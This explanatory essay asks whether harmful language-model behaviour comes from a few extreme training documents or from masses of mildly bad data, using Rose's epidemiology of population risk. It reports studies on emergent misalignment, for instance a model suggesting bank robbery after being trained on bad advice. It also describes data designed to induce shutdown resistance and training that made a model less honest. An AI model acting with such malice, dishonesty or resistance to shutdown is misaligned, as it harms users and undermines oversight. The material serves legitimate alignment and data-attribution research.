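# Do a few extreme documents or masses of mildly bad data drive harmful model behavior?

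## What are the two explanations of how training data cause harmful behavior?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions, and then on examples of the answers they want. How the model treats people therefore depends heavily on this data. When a model turns out to be abusive, dishonest or willing to help with crimes, it is natural to suspect the training data, but the cause could be a small part of that data or a large part.

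Take a chatbot that answers beginners with contempt. Suppose its training text consisted of 10 million web pages, of which 5,000 are openly abusive and another 5 million are only slightly dismissive: a forum reply that begins with "obviously", a manual that treats a common mistake as a sign of stupidity. On one explanation the 5,000 abusive pages did the damage. They are the extreme tail of the data, the small share that some measure ranks as worst. On the other explanation the abusive pages hardly matter, and the chatbot got its tone from the 5 million, the mild mass, none of which a reader would think worth deleting. The remedies differ accordingly. Someone who holds the first view will remove the tail and train on the rest. Someone who holds the second will try to shift the distribution, rewriting, replacing or adding documents until most of the data are a little better. (The epidemiologist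 Geoffrey Rose drew the same contrast in preventive medicine, between treating the few people at high risk and slightly lowering everyone's risk.)

Much research on the origins of model behavior assumes the first explanation. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) describe a "data attribution hypothesis", the belief that particular behaviors come from a particular set of training examples. They note that it implicitly assumes this set is small compared with the whole corpus. The two explanations disagree about whether the set is small.

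### Documents at each stage of training

Developers train a model in stages that use different units of data, and "document" can refer to any of these units. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model trains on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources such as crawled web pages and academic papers. The collection, Dolma 3, holds about 1.26 billion documents, each a single page or paper, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Midtraining continues on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix, here 100 billion tokens with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction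 data and written-out reasoning in this mix, so some midtraining documents already look like an assistant wrote them.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a document is a prompt with a response, and training makes the model more likely to respond that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, reports 2.1 million such examples. The next stage in that procedure is preference training, with 150,000 documents. Each is a prompt with two responses, one marked accepted and the other rejected, and the model learns from the difference between them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. No responses are stored, so the closest thing to a document is a prompt together with the grader's rule.

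"One percent of the data" differs greatly in size between training stages: 12.6 million documents in Dolma 3, 21,000 fine-tuning examples, and 1,500 preference pairs.

Hardly anything about the training data of the leading commercial models is public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the data a "proprietary mix" and lists deduplication and classification among the filtering methods. Outsiders cannot delete a document from the mix and retrain the model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed flattery through the training of three open models and notes that this would have been impossible with only the final weights. Even so, one of the three, Tülu 3, starts from a Llama model whose pretraining text is not available. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes Olmo and the open Apertus models because their training data are known and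 the developers saved copies of the models after each stage.

The experiments remain expensive despite this openness. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost $2.75 million. Nobody can repeat that for every deletion worth trying, so experimenters tend to use small models or study only the later stages of training. Findings also don't automatically carry over from one family of models to another. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but explicitly does not claim the same for other families.

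### Conduct, knowledge and personas

Contempt for beginners is part of a model's conduct, meaning what it tends to do. Conduct is separate from the information and abilities a model has, here called knowledge. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its developers left refusals out of its later training and then rewarded it for answering every query. This version presumably has about as much knowledge as the ordinary one but differs in what it will do with that knowledge. The distinction matters for tracing causes because an obscure fact has to come from documents that state or imply it, whereas a contemptuous tone can come from pages on any subject.

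A model can even behave harmfully in ways that its training data don't show. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on data that are bad in one narrow way. Wang and colleagues reproduced the experiment and found that bad advice has the same effect. After they trained a model on incorrect advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to get money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

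One account of why this happens involves personas, clusters of traits that a model has learned to produce together, as if they belonged to one character. In Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, training on insecure code could bring out a different character, one who would write such code on purpose, along with that character's other traits. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when a reasoning model they had rewarded for insecure code began to refer to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are confident that their account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete.

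### Filtering and the random-removal control

Filtering a dataset means scoring every document and deleting the worst. The score may come from a classifier or from another language model that reads each document. It may also be an influence score, which estimates, without retraining, how much one document changes a chosen behavior. A retraining test checks any of these scores by training a new model without the deleted documents and observing how it behaves.

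Removing documents at random can also reduce a harmful behavior, so a drop after filtering and retraining does not show that the filter removed the documents responsible. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model they trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72 percent of the time. When they deleted 6,000 documents at random, about half from each source, the rate fell to 13.94 percent. A filter that lowered the rate to 13 percent would therefore look successful but do barely better than random deletion. Testing a filter requires a random-removal control, which is a model retrained after deleting the same number of documents at random. Only the difference between the filtered model and this control is evidence that the filter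 works.

Two refinements are worth having. Training runs on identical data differ by chance, so Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran each filtering experiment 12 times, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. The control can also be narrower than the whole corpus. In work that Ai2 describes, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the literary documents that had most influenced its social reasoning, and they compared the result with unlearning random documents from the same literary category. A general loss of literature could then not explain the difference. (Unlearning adjusts a finished model, so this is a cheaper relative of the retraining test.)

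### A document that looks bad and a document that has influence

The worst documents to read are not necessarily the worst to train on. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, ranked preference pairs by how strongly each appeared to push an Olmo 2 model toward complying with harmful requests. Sexually explicit stories appeared at both ends of the ranking. In the pairs at the top, the accepted response supplied the story and the rejected one refused, while in the pairs at the bottom the refusal was accepted and the story rejected. A filter for explicit passages would remove both groups, even though the pairs at the bottom counteract the behavior.

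The two rankings also differ in fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues wrote two sets of incorrect answers in each field of advice, one with cartoonish errors (never see a doctor) and one with subtle errors. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment on average. Scoring may explain part of that gap, since models trained on the cartoonish errors more often gave absurd answers, which the graders counted as incoherent. Even so, the data that looked worse did no more harm. Paulo and colleagues compared the rankings directly on a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the bad from the good almost perfectly, with a score of 0.9998 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Influence scores separated them less well, at 0.9171, but filtering by influence changed the model's behavior at least as effectively.

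Whole datasets can mislead a reader too. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary data but induce an unrelated behavior, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples predicted the behavior correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model reached 86 percent, so the data did contain clues that people missed. Because the search selected for datasets whose effects are hard to predict by reading them, it shows that such datasets exist but not that they are common. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from practice, in which business-skill data made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

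Subliminal learning, a more famous example, deserves less weight. In it, a model acquires a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences written by a model that has the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect disappears when training changes all the model's weights instead of just a small add-on to them. The effect also usually disappears when the prompt's wording changes between training and testing.

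Ordinary notions of quality are also an unreliable guide. *DsDm* (2024) reports that selecting text that resembles "high quality" sources may not improve a model and can make it worse. Influence scores are estimates and have faults too. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), the standard kind ranks syntactically relevant examples highly, while a variant built on interpretable concepts finds examples closer in meaning to the behavior.

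The claim that a few extreme documents caused a harmful behavior is incomplete unless it specifies whether "extreme" refers to their content or their influence on the model. The few most influential documents may look mild. In that case, a small number of documents would still be responsible, but a reader searching for abusive text would not find them.

### What happens if the worst 1 percent goes?

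In the earlier example of 10 million pages, the worst 1 percent is 100,000 pages, which includes all 5,000 abusive pages and 95,000 of the dismissive ones. If we assume for simplicity that the influences of individual pages add up, the share of the total influence toward contempt that removing these pages would eliminate depends on how much stronger one abusive page's influence is than one dismissive page's.

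| Strength of one abusive page, relative to one dismissive page | Share of the push that disappears with the worst 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 percent |
| 100 times | 11 percent |
| 1,000 times | 51 percent |
| 10,000 times | 91 percent |

Deleting 1 percent of the pages at random would remove about 1 percent of the push in every row. Dismissive pages outnumber abusive ones a thousand to one, so the abusive pages contribute more in total only if an abusive page is more than a thousand times as strong as a dismissive one. If the tail explanation is right, it is that strong, and deleting the most extreme 1 percent should cause a large fall in harmful behavior that random deletion would not. The mild-mass explanation predicts that the two deletions would have such similar effects that chance variation between training runs could hide the difference.

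Some behaviors may have no identifiable set of extreme documents to delete. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines which brands Olmo 3 picks when asked to choose. Among 260,000 preference pairs, the accepted answer named the picked brand three times. These pairs gave the model almost no direct examples to learn from, though it could have learned the preference from indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

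The sum in the table assumes that influences add, but they may not. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* distinguishes behaviors that require a few particular documents from behaviors that any large enough part of the data will produce. We would expect the second kind under the persona account. Removing a few documents eliminates only the first kind, because the data behind the second are redundant. For example, the abusive pages alone might be enough to make the chatbot contemptuous, and so might the dismissive pages, in which case deleting just one group would change nothing.

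This test can support the tail explanation more strongly than it can count against it. If deleting the worst 1 percent of documents reduces the behavior far more than random deletion does, those documents mattered, which strongly supports the tail explanation. If it doesn't, the many mildly bad documents may be responsible, but the ranking may also have left the influential documents out of the worst 1 percent, or the remaining data may have been enough to cause the behavior without them.

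## Why can many people at low risk produce more disease than a few at high risk?

The number of disease cases in a group is the group's size multiplied by its members' average risk. A large group can therefore produce more cases than a small one even when each of its members has a much lower risk. Geoffrey Rose, who studied heart disease at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, based a theory of prevention on this arithmetic in papers published in 1981 and 1985. His simplest example, in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), is Down syndrome, which becomes more likely as the mother's age rises.

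| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of Down syndrome cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 to 34 | 1.3 | 16 percent | 20 percent |
| 35 to 39 | 3.7 | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| 40 to 44 | 13.1 | 0.95 percent | 11 percent |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05 percent | 2 percent |

Mothers aged 45 or over are about 50 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with Down syndrome, but the younger group has 78 percent of all births and half of the cases. Women aged 40 or over have 1 percent of the births and 13 percent of the cases, so a hospital that offered prenatal tests only to them would miss the other 87 percent. Rose thought that many people at low risk commonly produce more cases than a few at high risk, and that this limits how much disease doctors can prevent by focusing on the high-risk group.

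### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Doctors ask why a particular patient fell ill. Rose argued that this is a different question from why a population has so much of a disease, and that the two may have different answers. He distinguished the causes of cases from the causes of incidence, which is the rate at which new cases appear.

Rose illustrated the difference with the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two populations, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same proportion within each population, and Rose thought the reasons for this variation might well be the same in both, mainly genetic. But the whole London distribution was higher, and hypertension was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads. A researcher could therefore fully explain why one civil servant has higher blood pressure than another without knowing why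 hypertension is so common in London.

Rose's cholesterol example was more extreme. Coronary heart disease was very common in East Finland and rare in Japan, and their cholesterol distributions barely overlapped. Each country had men whose cholesterol was high by local standards, and a geneticist could study why. But to learn why Finland had so much heart disease, Rose wrote, one would have to study what in the national diet had raised everybody's cholesterol.

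A cause that affects everyone equally is the hardest to find. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a comparison of people with and without lung cancer would show no difference in smoking, and the disease would look genetic. Rose also gave a real example that may work the same way. Towns with softer water tend to have more deaths from cardiovascular disease across Britain, but not within Scotland, where all the water is soft. If the water does have an effect, a study that compared sick and healthy Scots could not have detected it.

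### The high-risk strategy and the population strategy

Each kind of cause has a matching approach to prevention. Under the high-risk strategy, doctors screen for the people most likely to fall ill and treat them. Rose compared the intended effect to cutting off the end of the risk distribution. Under the population strategy, a government or health service tries to move the whole distribution by lowering everyone's exposure a little.

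Rose saw real advantages in the high-risk strategy. Patients and doctors are better motivated when the patient has a special reason to act. In a trial that Rose helped to run, researchers screened about 20,000 London civil servants and selected some 1,500 smokers with signs of high cardiorespiratory risk. They advised a random half of these men to stop smoking, with excellent results. The strategy also concentrates limited medical time on the people who stand to gain most, and if a treatment's side effects are much the same for everyone, the balance of benefit and harm is best for those at greatest risk.

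The main weakness of focusing prevention on people at high risk is that doctors predict disease badly. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, 2 percent of the men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of a poor blood supply to the heart. Over five years, 22 percent of this group had a heart attack, compared with 4 percent of all the men in the study. Most of the group therefore had no heart attack, and 88 percent of the heart attacks happened to men outside it. Rose realized that even for a man in the lowest risk group in a Western country, the most common cause of death was coronary heart disease.

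The high-risk strategy also leaves the causes of the disease in place, so each generation brings new people to screen and treat. By contrast, using data from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease, Rose calculated that lowering the whole distribution of blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would prevent about 30 percent of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

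The difficulty with the population strategy is what Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure can greatly benefit a population yet offer "little to each participating individual". Most participants would have stayed well anyway. Seat belts are a standard example, since many hundreds of people must wear them to prevent one death, according to Travelwest's *The prevention paradox and population strategies applied to transport*.

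Other writers use the name for the pattern in the Down syndrome table, in which most cases come from people at low risk. *Alcohol-Related Injuries*, a study of emergency patients in Missouri, defines it this way. The two senses often apply together, but not always. A vaccine against a rare disease that threatens everyone equally fits only the first sense, because it offers little to each recipient but no group is at higher risk than another.

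When each person gains so little, a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though only about one person in 1,000 had a fatal complication each year. He therefore distinguished between removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, and adding something new, such as a drug. Removing an exposure can be presumed fairly safe, but those who advocate adding something must first show that it is safe. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) observes that people came to accept Rose's general argument while his warnings "seem to have been lost".

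### The share of cases due to each level of exposure

The Down syndrome table includes every case in each age group, even those that would have occurred whatever the mother's age. Planning prevention requires an estimate of the excess, the cases that would not occur without the exposure. Relative risk, the risk of exposed people divided by the risk of unexposed people, does not measure this excess because it does not reflect how many people are exposed. Rose called it perhaps the best measure of a cause's force but "no measure at all" of its importance to public health.

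The attributable fraction combines the two. Suppose that an exposure has several levels, that a share p_i of the population is at level i, and that these people have a relative risk of RR_i compared with unexposed people. The fraction of all cases due to level i is

**p_i(RR_i − 1) / (1 + Σ p_j(RR_j − 1))**

where the sum runs over all the exposed levels. The numerator is the excess at level i, and the denominator is the total number of cases, both expressed as multiples of the number that would occur if nobody were exposed. The formula assumes that the exposure really causes the excess. It divides up the cases due to a single exposure. Fractions for different causes of a disease need not add up to 100 percent, since removing either of two causes may prevent the same case.

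Suppose a disease strikes 1 percent of unexposed people. In a population of 100,000, 5 percent are heavily exposed, with a relative risk of 4, and 60 percent are lightly exposed, with a relative risk of 1.5. The 5,000 heavily exposed people have 200 cases, of which 50 would have occurred anyway, so their excess is 150. The 60,000 lightly exposed people have 900 cases, an excess of 300. The 35,000 unexposed people have 350 cases, for a total of 1,450. Heavy exposure therefore accounts for 10.3 percent of all cases and light exposure for 20.7 percent. Eliminating light exposure would prevent twice as many cases as eliminating heavy exposure, even though light exposure raises a person's risk by only 50 percent.

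If the relative risk of the heavily exposed group rises to 20 and everything else stays the same, their excess grows from 150 cases to 950, and the total rises to 2,250. Heavy exposure then accounts for 42.2 percent of cases and light exposure for 13.3 percent, so the low-risk majority no longer produces most of the preventable disease. The two groups contribute equally at a relative risk of 7, because there are 12 times as many lightly exposed people and each heavily exposed person's excess risk is 12 times as large (6 compared with 0.5). In general, if the larger group has N times as many people, it contributes more excess cases whenever the smaller group's excess risk per person is less than N times as large.

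Applying the formula to Rose's own table shows that about 35 percent of Down syndrome cases would disappear if every mother had the risk of a mother under 30. Mothers aged 30 to 34 account for roughly 9 of those percentage points, mothers aged 35 to 39 for 14, and mothers aged 40 and over for 12. Mothers under 30 have half of the cases, but none of these cases are due to greater age. So even when many cases occur among people at low risk, those cases may not be preventable. The population strategy can work only if people at low risk have some exposure that can be reduced.

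### How steep the risk curve has to be

Blood pressure and cholesterol vary continuously, so any division into heavy and light exposure is somewhat arbitrary. We can avoid that division with a simple model in which exposure x follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and a person's risk is proportional to exp(bx). Risk then rises by the same percentage with each additional unit of exposure, and the constant b determines that percentage.

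The number of cases at each level of exposure is proportional to the number of people at that level multiplied by their risk. If exposure x follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and risk is proportional to exp(bx), multiplying the two gives another normal curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + bs². The people who fall ill therefore have the same spread of exposures as the whole population, but their average exposure is bs standard deviations higher. The top 5 percent of the population by exposure begins 1.645 standard deviations above the population mean, so its share of the cases is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − bs.

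The population strategy lowers everyone's exposure. A reduction of 0.2 standard deviations multiplies each person's risk, and therefore the number of cases, by exp(−0.2bs). If blood pressure had a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg, for example, everyone's would fall by 4 mm Hg.

| bs | Risk of a person one standard deviation above the mean, relative to a person at the mean | Share of cases in the top 5 percent | Share of cases prevented by moving everyone down 0.2 s | Cut in the top group's risk needed to prevent as many |
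|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 13 percent | 10 percent | 75 percent |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 26 percent | 18 percent | 70 percent |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 64 percent | 33 percent | 52 percent |

Where most cases arise depends on how steeply risk rises with exposure. If log risk rises by 0.5 with each standard deviation of exposure (bs = 0.5), 87 percent of cases arise outside the most exposed 5 percent of the population, as Rose's argument requires. If bs is 2, nearly two thirds arise within that 5 percent. The top 5 percent produces most of the cases only when bs exceeds 1.645, meaning risk rises more than fivefold with each standard deviation.

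The best strategy also depends on how well the treatment works. In every row of the table, a treatment that eliminated the top group's risk would prevent more cases than the small shift, but few treatments do that. One that halved the group's risk would prevent about 6, 13 and 32 percent of cases, which is less than the shift would prevent in the first two rows and about the same in the third. These comparisons would also change with the size of the shift.

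The model also reproduces the prevention paradox in Rose's sense. Suppose the average risk is 1 percent and bs is 1. The shift lowers the average risk to 0.82 percent, so about 550 people must change their habits for one of them to avoid the disease. A treatment that halved the risk of the top 5 percent would help one patient in every 39, a much larger share, but it would prevent fewer cases in total. Epidemiologists call figures like 550 and 39 the number needed to treat, which *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* also uses to explain Rose's paradox.

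### Alcohol and the choice of measure

Risk may rise exponentially with consumption, but it may also rise in a straight line, or stay near zero up to a threshold and then climb quickly. Ole-Jørgen Skog, a Norwegian alcohol researcher, showed in 1999 that the shape of this curve determines whether moderate drinkers produce most of the harm from alcohol. Imagine 100 drinkers, 90 of whom have one drink a day and 10 of whom have eight. If harm is proportional to consumption, the moderate drinkers account for 53 percent of it, because they consume 90 of the 170 drinks. If harm grows with the square of consumption, their share falls to 12 percent. Moderate drinkers in the same population can therefore account for most of one kind of harm but not of another.

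Alcohol research also shows that the result can depend heavily on how one measures exposure. In 1986 Norman Kreitman, who classified people by how much they usually drank, reported that moderate drinkers had more alcohol problems in total than heavy drinkers. Tim Stockwell and colleagues reanalyzed his data, along with an Australian survey, in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*. The paradox disappeared when they looked instead at how much people drank on the heaviest of the last four days, or on the day when the harm occurred. Most of the harm came from occasional heavy drinking by people whose average consumption was low or medium.

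Kreitman's moderate drinkers were thus at low risk only on average. They were at high risk on a few evenings, and most of the harm came from those evenings. The high-risk strategy is still hard to apply, because those evenings are spread across a large number of ordinary drinkers. *Revising the preventive paradox* (Gmel, Klingemann and colleagues, 2001) found in Swiss data that most binge drinkers have low average consumption, as Skog had argued. A clinic that treated only people with the highest average consumption would miss most of them.

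### Whether the extremes move with the average

Rose believed that a population's extreme cases are part of its distribution and shift when the distribution shifts. He and Simon Day tested this in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), using data on 52 populations in 32 countries. They compared each population's average for a characteristic with the share of its people above a high threshold. The correlation was 0.85 for blood pressure and hypertension, 0.94 for body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) and obesity, 0.97 for alcohol and heavy drinking, and 0.78 for sodium.

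For example, if systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) has a mean of 125 mm Hg and a standard deviation of 15, about 16 percent of people are above the threshold of 140 for hypertension. If the mean falls to 120 and the spread stays the same, 9 percent are above it. A drop of 5 mm Hg, which few patients would notice, therefore removes more than two fifths of the cases.

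Part of the correlation is automatic, because heavy drinkers raise their population's average. Rose and Day therefore also calculated correlations with the average of the remaining people. Beyond this automatic effect, the finding shows that the spread is fairly stable across populations. If some populations had much wider distributions than others, the average would be a poor guide to the number of extreme cases.

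The rule works less well at the low end of a distribution. Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, repeated the analysis with data on 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries. Average BMI again correlated almost perfectly with obesity (0.97), but less strongly with underweight (−0.82) and severe undernutrition (−0.61). Each additional point of average BMI was associated with a 4.2-percentage-point rise in obesity but only a 0.32-percentage-point fall in severe undernutrition. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that the distribution widens as average BMI rises, mostly on the heavy side, rather than shifting uniformly. Severe undernutrition is also rarer than obesity and has less effect on the average, which may explain some of the difference.

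Both studies compare populations at one point in time, so they cannot show that lowering a population's average would reduce extreme cases.

### Objections to Rose

According to the summary in UMass Boston's *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, Bruce Charlton argued in 1995 that no direct evidence supports Rose's distinction between the causes of individual cases and the causes of incidence, and that it is a mistake to treat a population as if it were a patient. Rose's comparisons between countries are open to doubt, since Finland and Japan differ in much besides dietary fat. Rose's best reply is that migrants tend to acquire the disease rates of the country they move to. This makes a genetic explanation of the differences between countries unlikely and shows that something in the environment affects incidence, but it doesn't identify what. A large group at low risk can still produce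 more cases than a small group at high risk, because that arithmetic doesn't depend on Rose's distinction.

Charlton also objected that population strategies let governments interfere in too many parts of people's lives, perhaps without making any difference to a given person's health. Rose conceded that the benefit to each individual is small, which is the prevention paradox. He demanded evidence of safety before anyone adds a new drug or habit, and this answers some of the worry about interference. But how far a government should go to change what people eat is a political question, and it can't be settled by counting cases.

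Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued in 2008 that population strategies can widen the health gap between rich and poor, because people with more money and education benefit from them sooner. Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2009 that this depends on the kind of measure. A campaign that urges people to eat less salt relies on each person's knowledge and means, while a rule that makes bakers use less salt reaches everyone who buys bread. Rose had noted that the high-risk strategy has a similar problem, because the people who come forward for screening are often those least at risk.

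Targeting the many people at low risk also raises a question of fairness. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose, then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 on the motorway when they could have been chasing reckless young drivers. John does not think such reactions are simply irrational. In his view, our duty to help the people in greatest danger sometimes conflicts with our duty to achieve the best total outcome.

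The most serious challenge is quantitative. Rose had compared the population strategy with treating everyone whose cholesterol was above a threshold, but doctors later began to estimate a patient's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many deaths from coronary heart disease each approach would prevent in Canada over ten years.

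| Strategy | Share of adults treated | Deaths prevented over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2 percent | All | 5,160 |
| Give statins to people with high cholesterol | 11.1 percent | 15,500 |
| Give statins to people at high overall risk | 12.9 percent | 35,800 |

Choosing patients for statins, which lower cholesterol, by overall risk rather than by cholesterol alone more than doubled the number of deaths prevented, although it added fewer than 2 percent of adults to the treated group. Two thirds of the patients chosen this way had cholesterol below the old threshold. In the normal model, risk rises only gradually with cholesterol alone but steeply with a score that combines many factors. Over half of the adults had less than a 0.1 percent risk of dying of coronary heart disease within ten years, so almost no intervention could prevent many deaths among them.

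These figures assume that every patient takes the statins. If only 16 percent did, the overall-risk strategy would prevent no more deaths than lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2 percent. The size of that reduction matters just as much. Manuel and colleagues chose 2 percent because large populations had achieved about that much over a decade. Jonathan Emberson and colleagues had assumed 10 percent reductions in both cholesterol and blood pressure, and concluded that the population strategy was better. If the benefit grows in proportion, a 10 percent reduction in cholesterol alone would prevent roughly 25,000 of the Canadian deaths, about as many as the overall-risk strategy would if 70 or 80 percent of patients took their statins. Manuel and colleagues considered 10 percent optimistic. They also objected that Emberson's analysis left out people who already had heart disease, who accounted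 for 35 percent of the deaths predicted in their own analysis. They declined to say which strategy was better and recommended using both.

The overall-risk strategy also works partly because statins reduce coronary events even in patients whose cholesterol is normal, so a doctor can prescribe them without knowing why a patient is at high risk. Other treatments may work only on one cause, and a risk score that relies heavily on age or sex does little to show whether a patient has that cause. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment.

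## Can a share of a model's behavior be assigned to a set of documents?

Rose could count cases because each person has their own risk and either falls ill or stays well. Nobody can count how many of a chatbot's contemptuous answers to attribute to the dismissive pages in its training data, because the model produces every answer after learning from all the pages together.

### From people to documents

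In the comparison with disease, a case is one harmful answer, and risk is the probability that the model gives such an answer to a question. Each occasion on which someone asks the model something therefore corresponds to a person. Documents correspond to an exposure, such as cigarettes, even though they resemble a population in being numerous and ranging from mild to extreme.

Exposure also differs, because people smoke different amounts, whereas every answer comes from a model trained on the whole corpus. This resembles Rose's imaginary country in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Comparing a model's harmful answers with its harmless ones can show which questions trigger the behavior, but not which documents caused it. Identifying the documents requires a comparison with another model trained on different data. This comparison can be cleaner than Rose's comparisons between countries,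 because experimenters can train two models that are the same, apart from chance, except for the documents removed from one model's training data.

The most serious difference is that the effects of separate documents may not be additive. An epidemiologist studying a non-infectious disease can add up the cases in two groups because one person's cholesterol has no effect on another person's heart. Documents all act on the same model, so the effect of one may depend on which others are present. The individual influences of many mild documents could add up to more than those of a few extreme ones, even if the mild documents together make no difference to the model's behavior.

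### An attributable fraction for training data

The attributable fraction can nevertheless be adapted, because it only compares what happens with an exposure to what would happen without it. Let D be the training data and S a set of documents in it. B(D) is the rate of the harmful behavior in models trained on D, averaged over several training runs, and B0 is the rate in models trained with no bad data. The fraction of the behavior attributable to S is then

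**(B(D) − B(D without S)) / (B(D) − B0)**

No published study appears to apply the attributable fraction to training data, so this definition is an adaptation. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) divide the fall in disease by all disease, including cases that would occur without any of the risk factors. The definition here subtracts B0 from the denominator, because a model may occasionally misbehave without any bad data, or a grader may misjudge a harmless answer. Suppose that removing S lowers the rate from 40 percent to 25 percent, and that B0 is 10 percent. S then accounts for 50 percent of the excess but 37.5 percent of all harmful answers.

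The attributable fraction can be negative, since some documents counteract the behavior and removing them makes it more common. It can also be large for ordinary documents. In Rosser and Lee's financial-advice experiment, the randomly deleted half of the data had an attributable fraction of 26 percent, assuming B0 was zero. The fraction for the worst documents should therefore also be compared with the fraction for documents removed at random.

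### One dataset and three response curves

Suppose the contemptuous chatbot's training data contain 100 abusive documents and 5,000 slightly dismissive ones, among many harmless ones. A document's weight measures how strongly it pushes the model toward contempt. Each abusive document has a weight of 20, and each dismissive one has a weight of 1. The abusive documents therefore supply a dose of 2,000 and the dismissive ones a dose of 5,000, or 7,000 in total. The chatbot is contemptuous in 40 percent of its answers, and B0 is zero.

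The effect of removing either group depends on how the behavior responds to the dose. In the simplest case the response is linear, so half the dose produces half the contempt. But the rate might instead rise to 40 percent by a dose of 1,500 and stay there, or remain at zero until the dose exceeds 6,000 and then jump to 40 percent.

| | Linear response | Saturates at 1,500 | Needs more than 6,000 |
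|---|---|---|---|
| Rate after removing the abusive documents | 28.6 percent | 40 percent | 0 percent |
| Rate after removing the dismissive documents | 11.4 percent | 40 percent | 0 percent |
| Rate after halving the weight of every dismissive document | 25.7 percent | 40 percent | 0 percent |
| Rate after removing both groups | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Fraction attributable to the abusive documents | 28.6 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent |
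| Fraction attributable to the dismissive documents | 71.4 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Sum of the two fractions | 100 percent | 0 percent | 200 percent |

(That 28.6 appears in the first column as both a rate and a fraction is a coincidence.)

Rose's arithmetic also applies to the linear case. The dismissive documents cause most of the harm, although each one adds less than 0.006 percentage points to the rate. Making all of them half as dismissive lowers the rate slightly more than deleting every abusive document. Yet rewriting any one of them would make no noticeable difference, which is the prevention paradox again.

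In the saturating case, either group alone is enough to cause all of the contempt, so removing one changes nothing. Halving the dismissive documents' weight also changes nothing, because it leaves a dose of 4,500. When the behavior needs a dose above 6,000, removing either group ends the contempt completely. The fractions then add up to 200 percent because each group gets full credit for the same answers.

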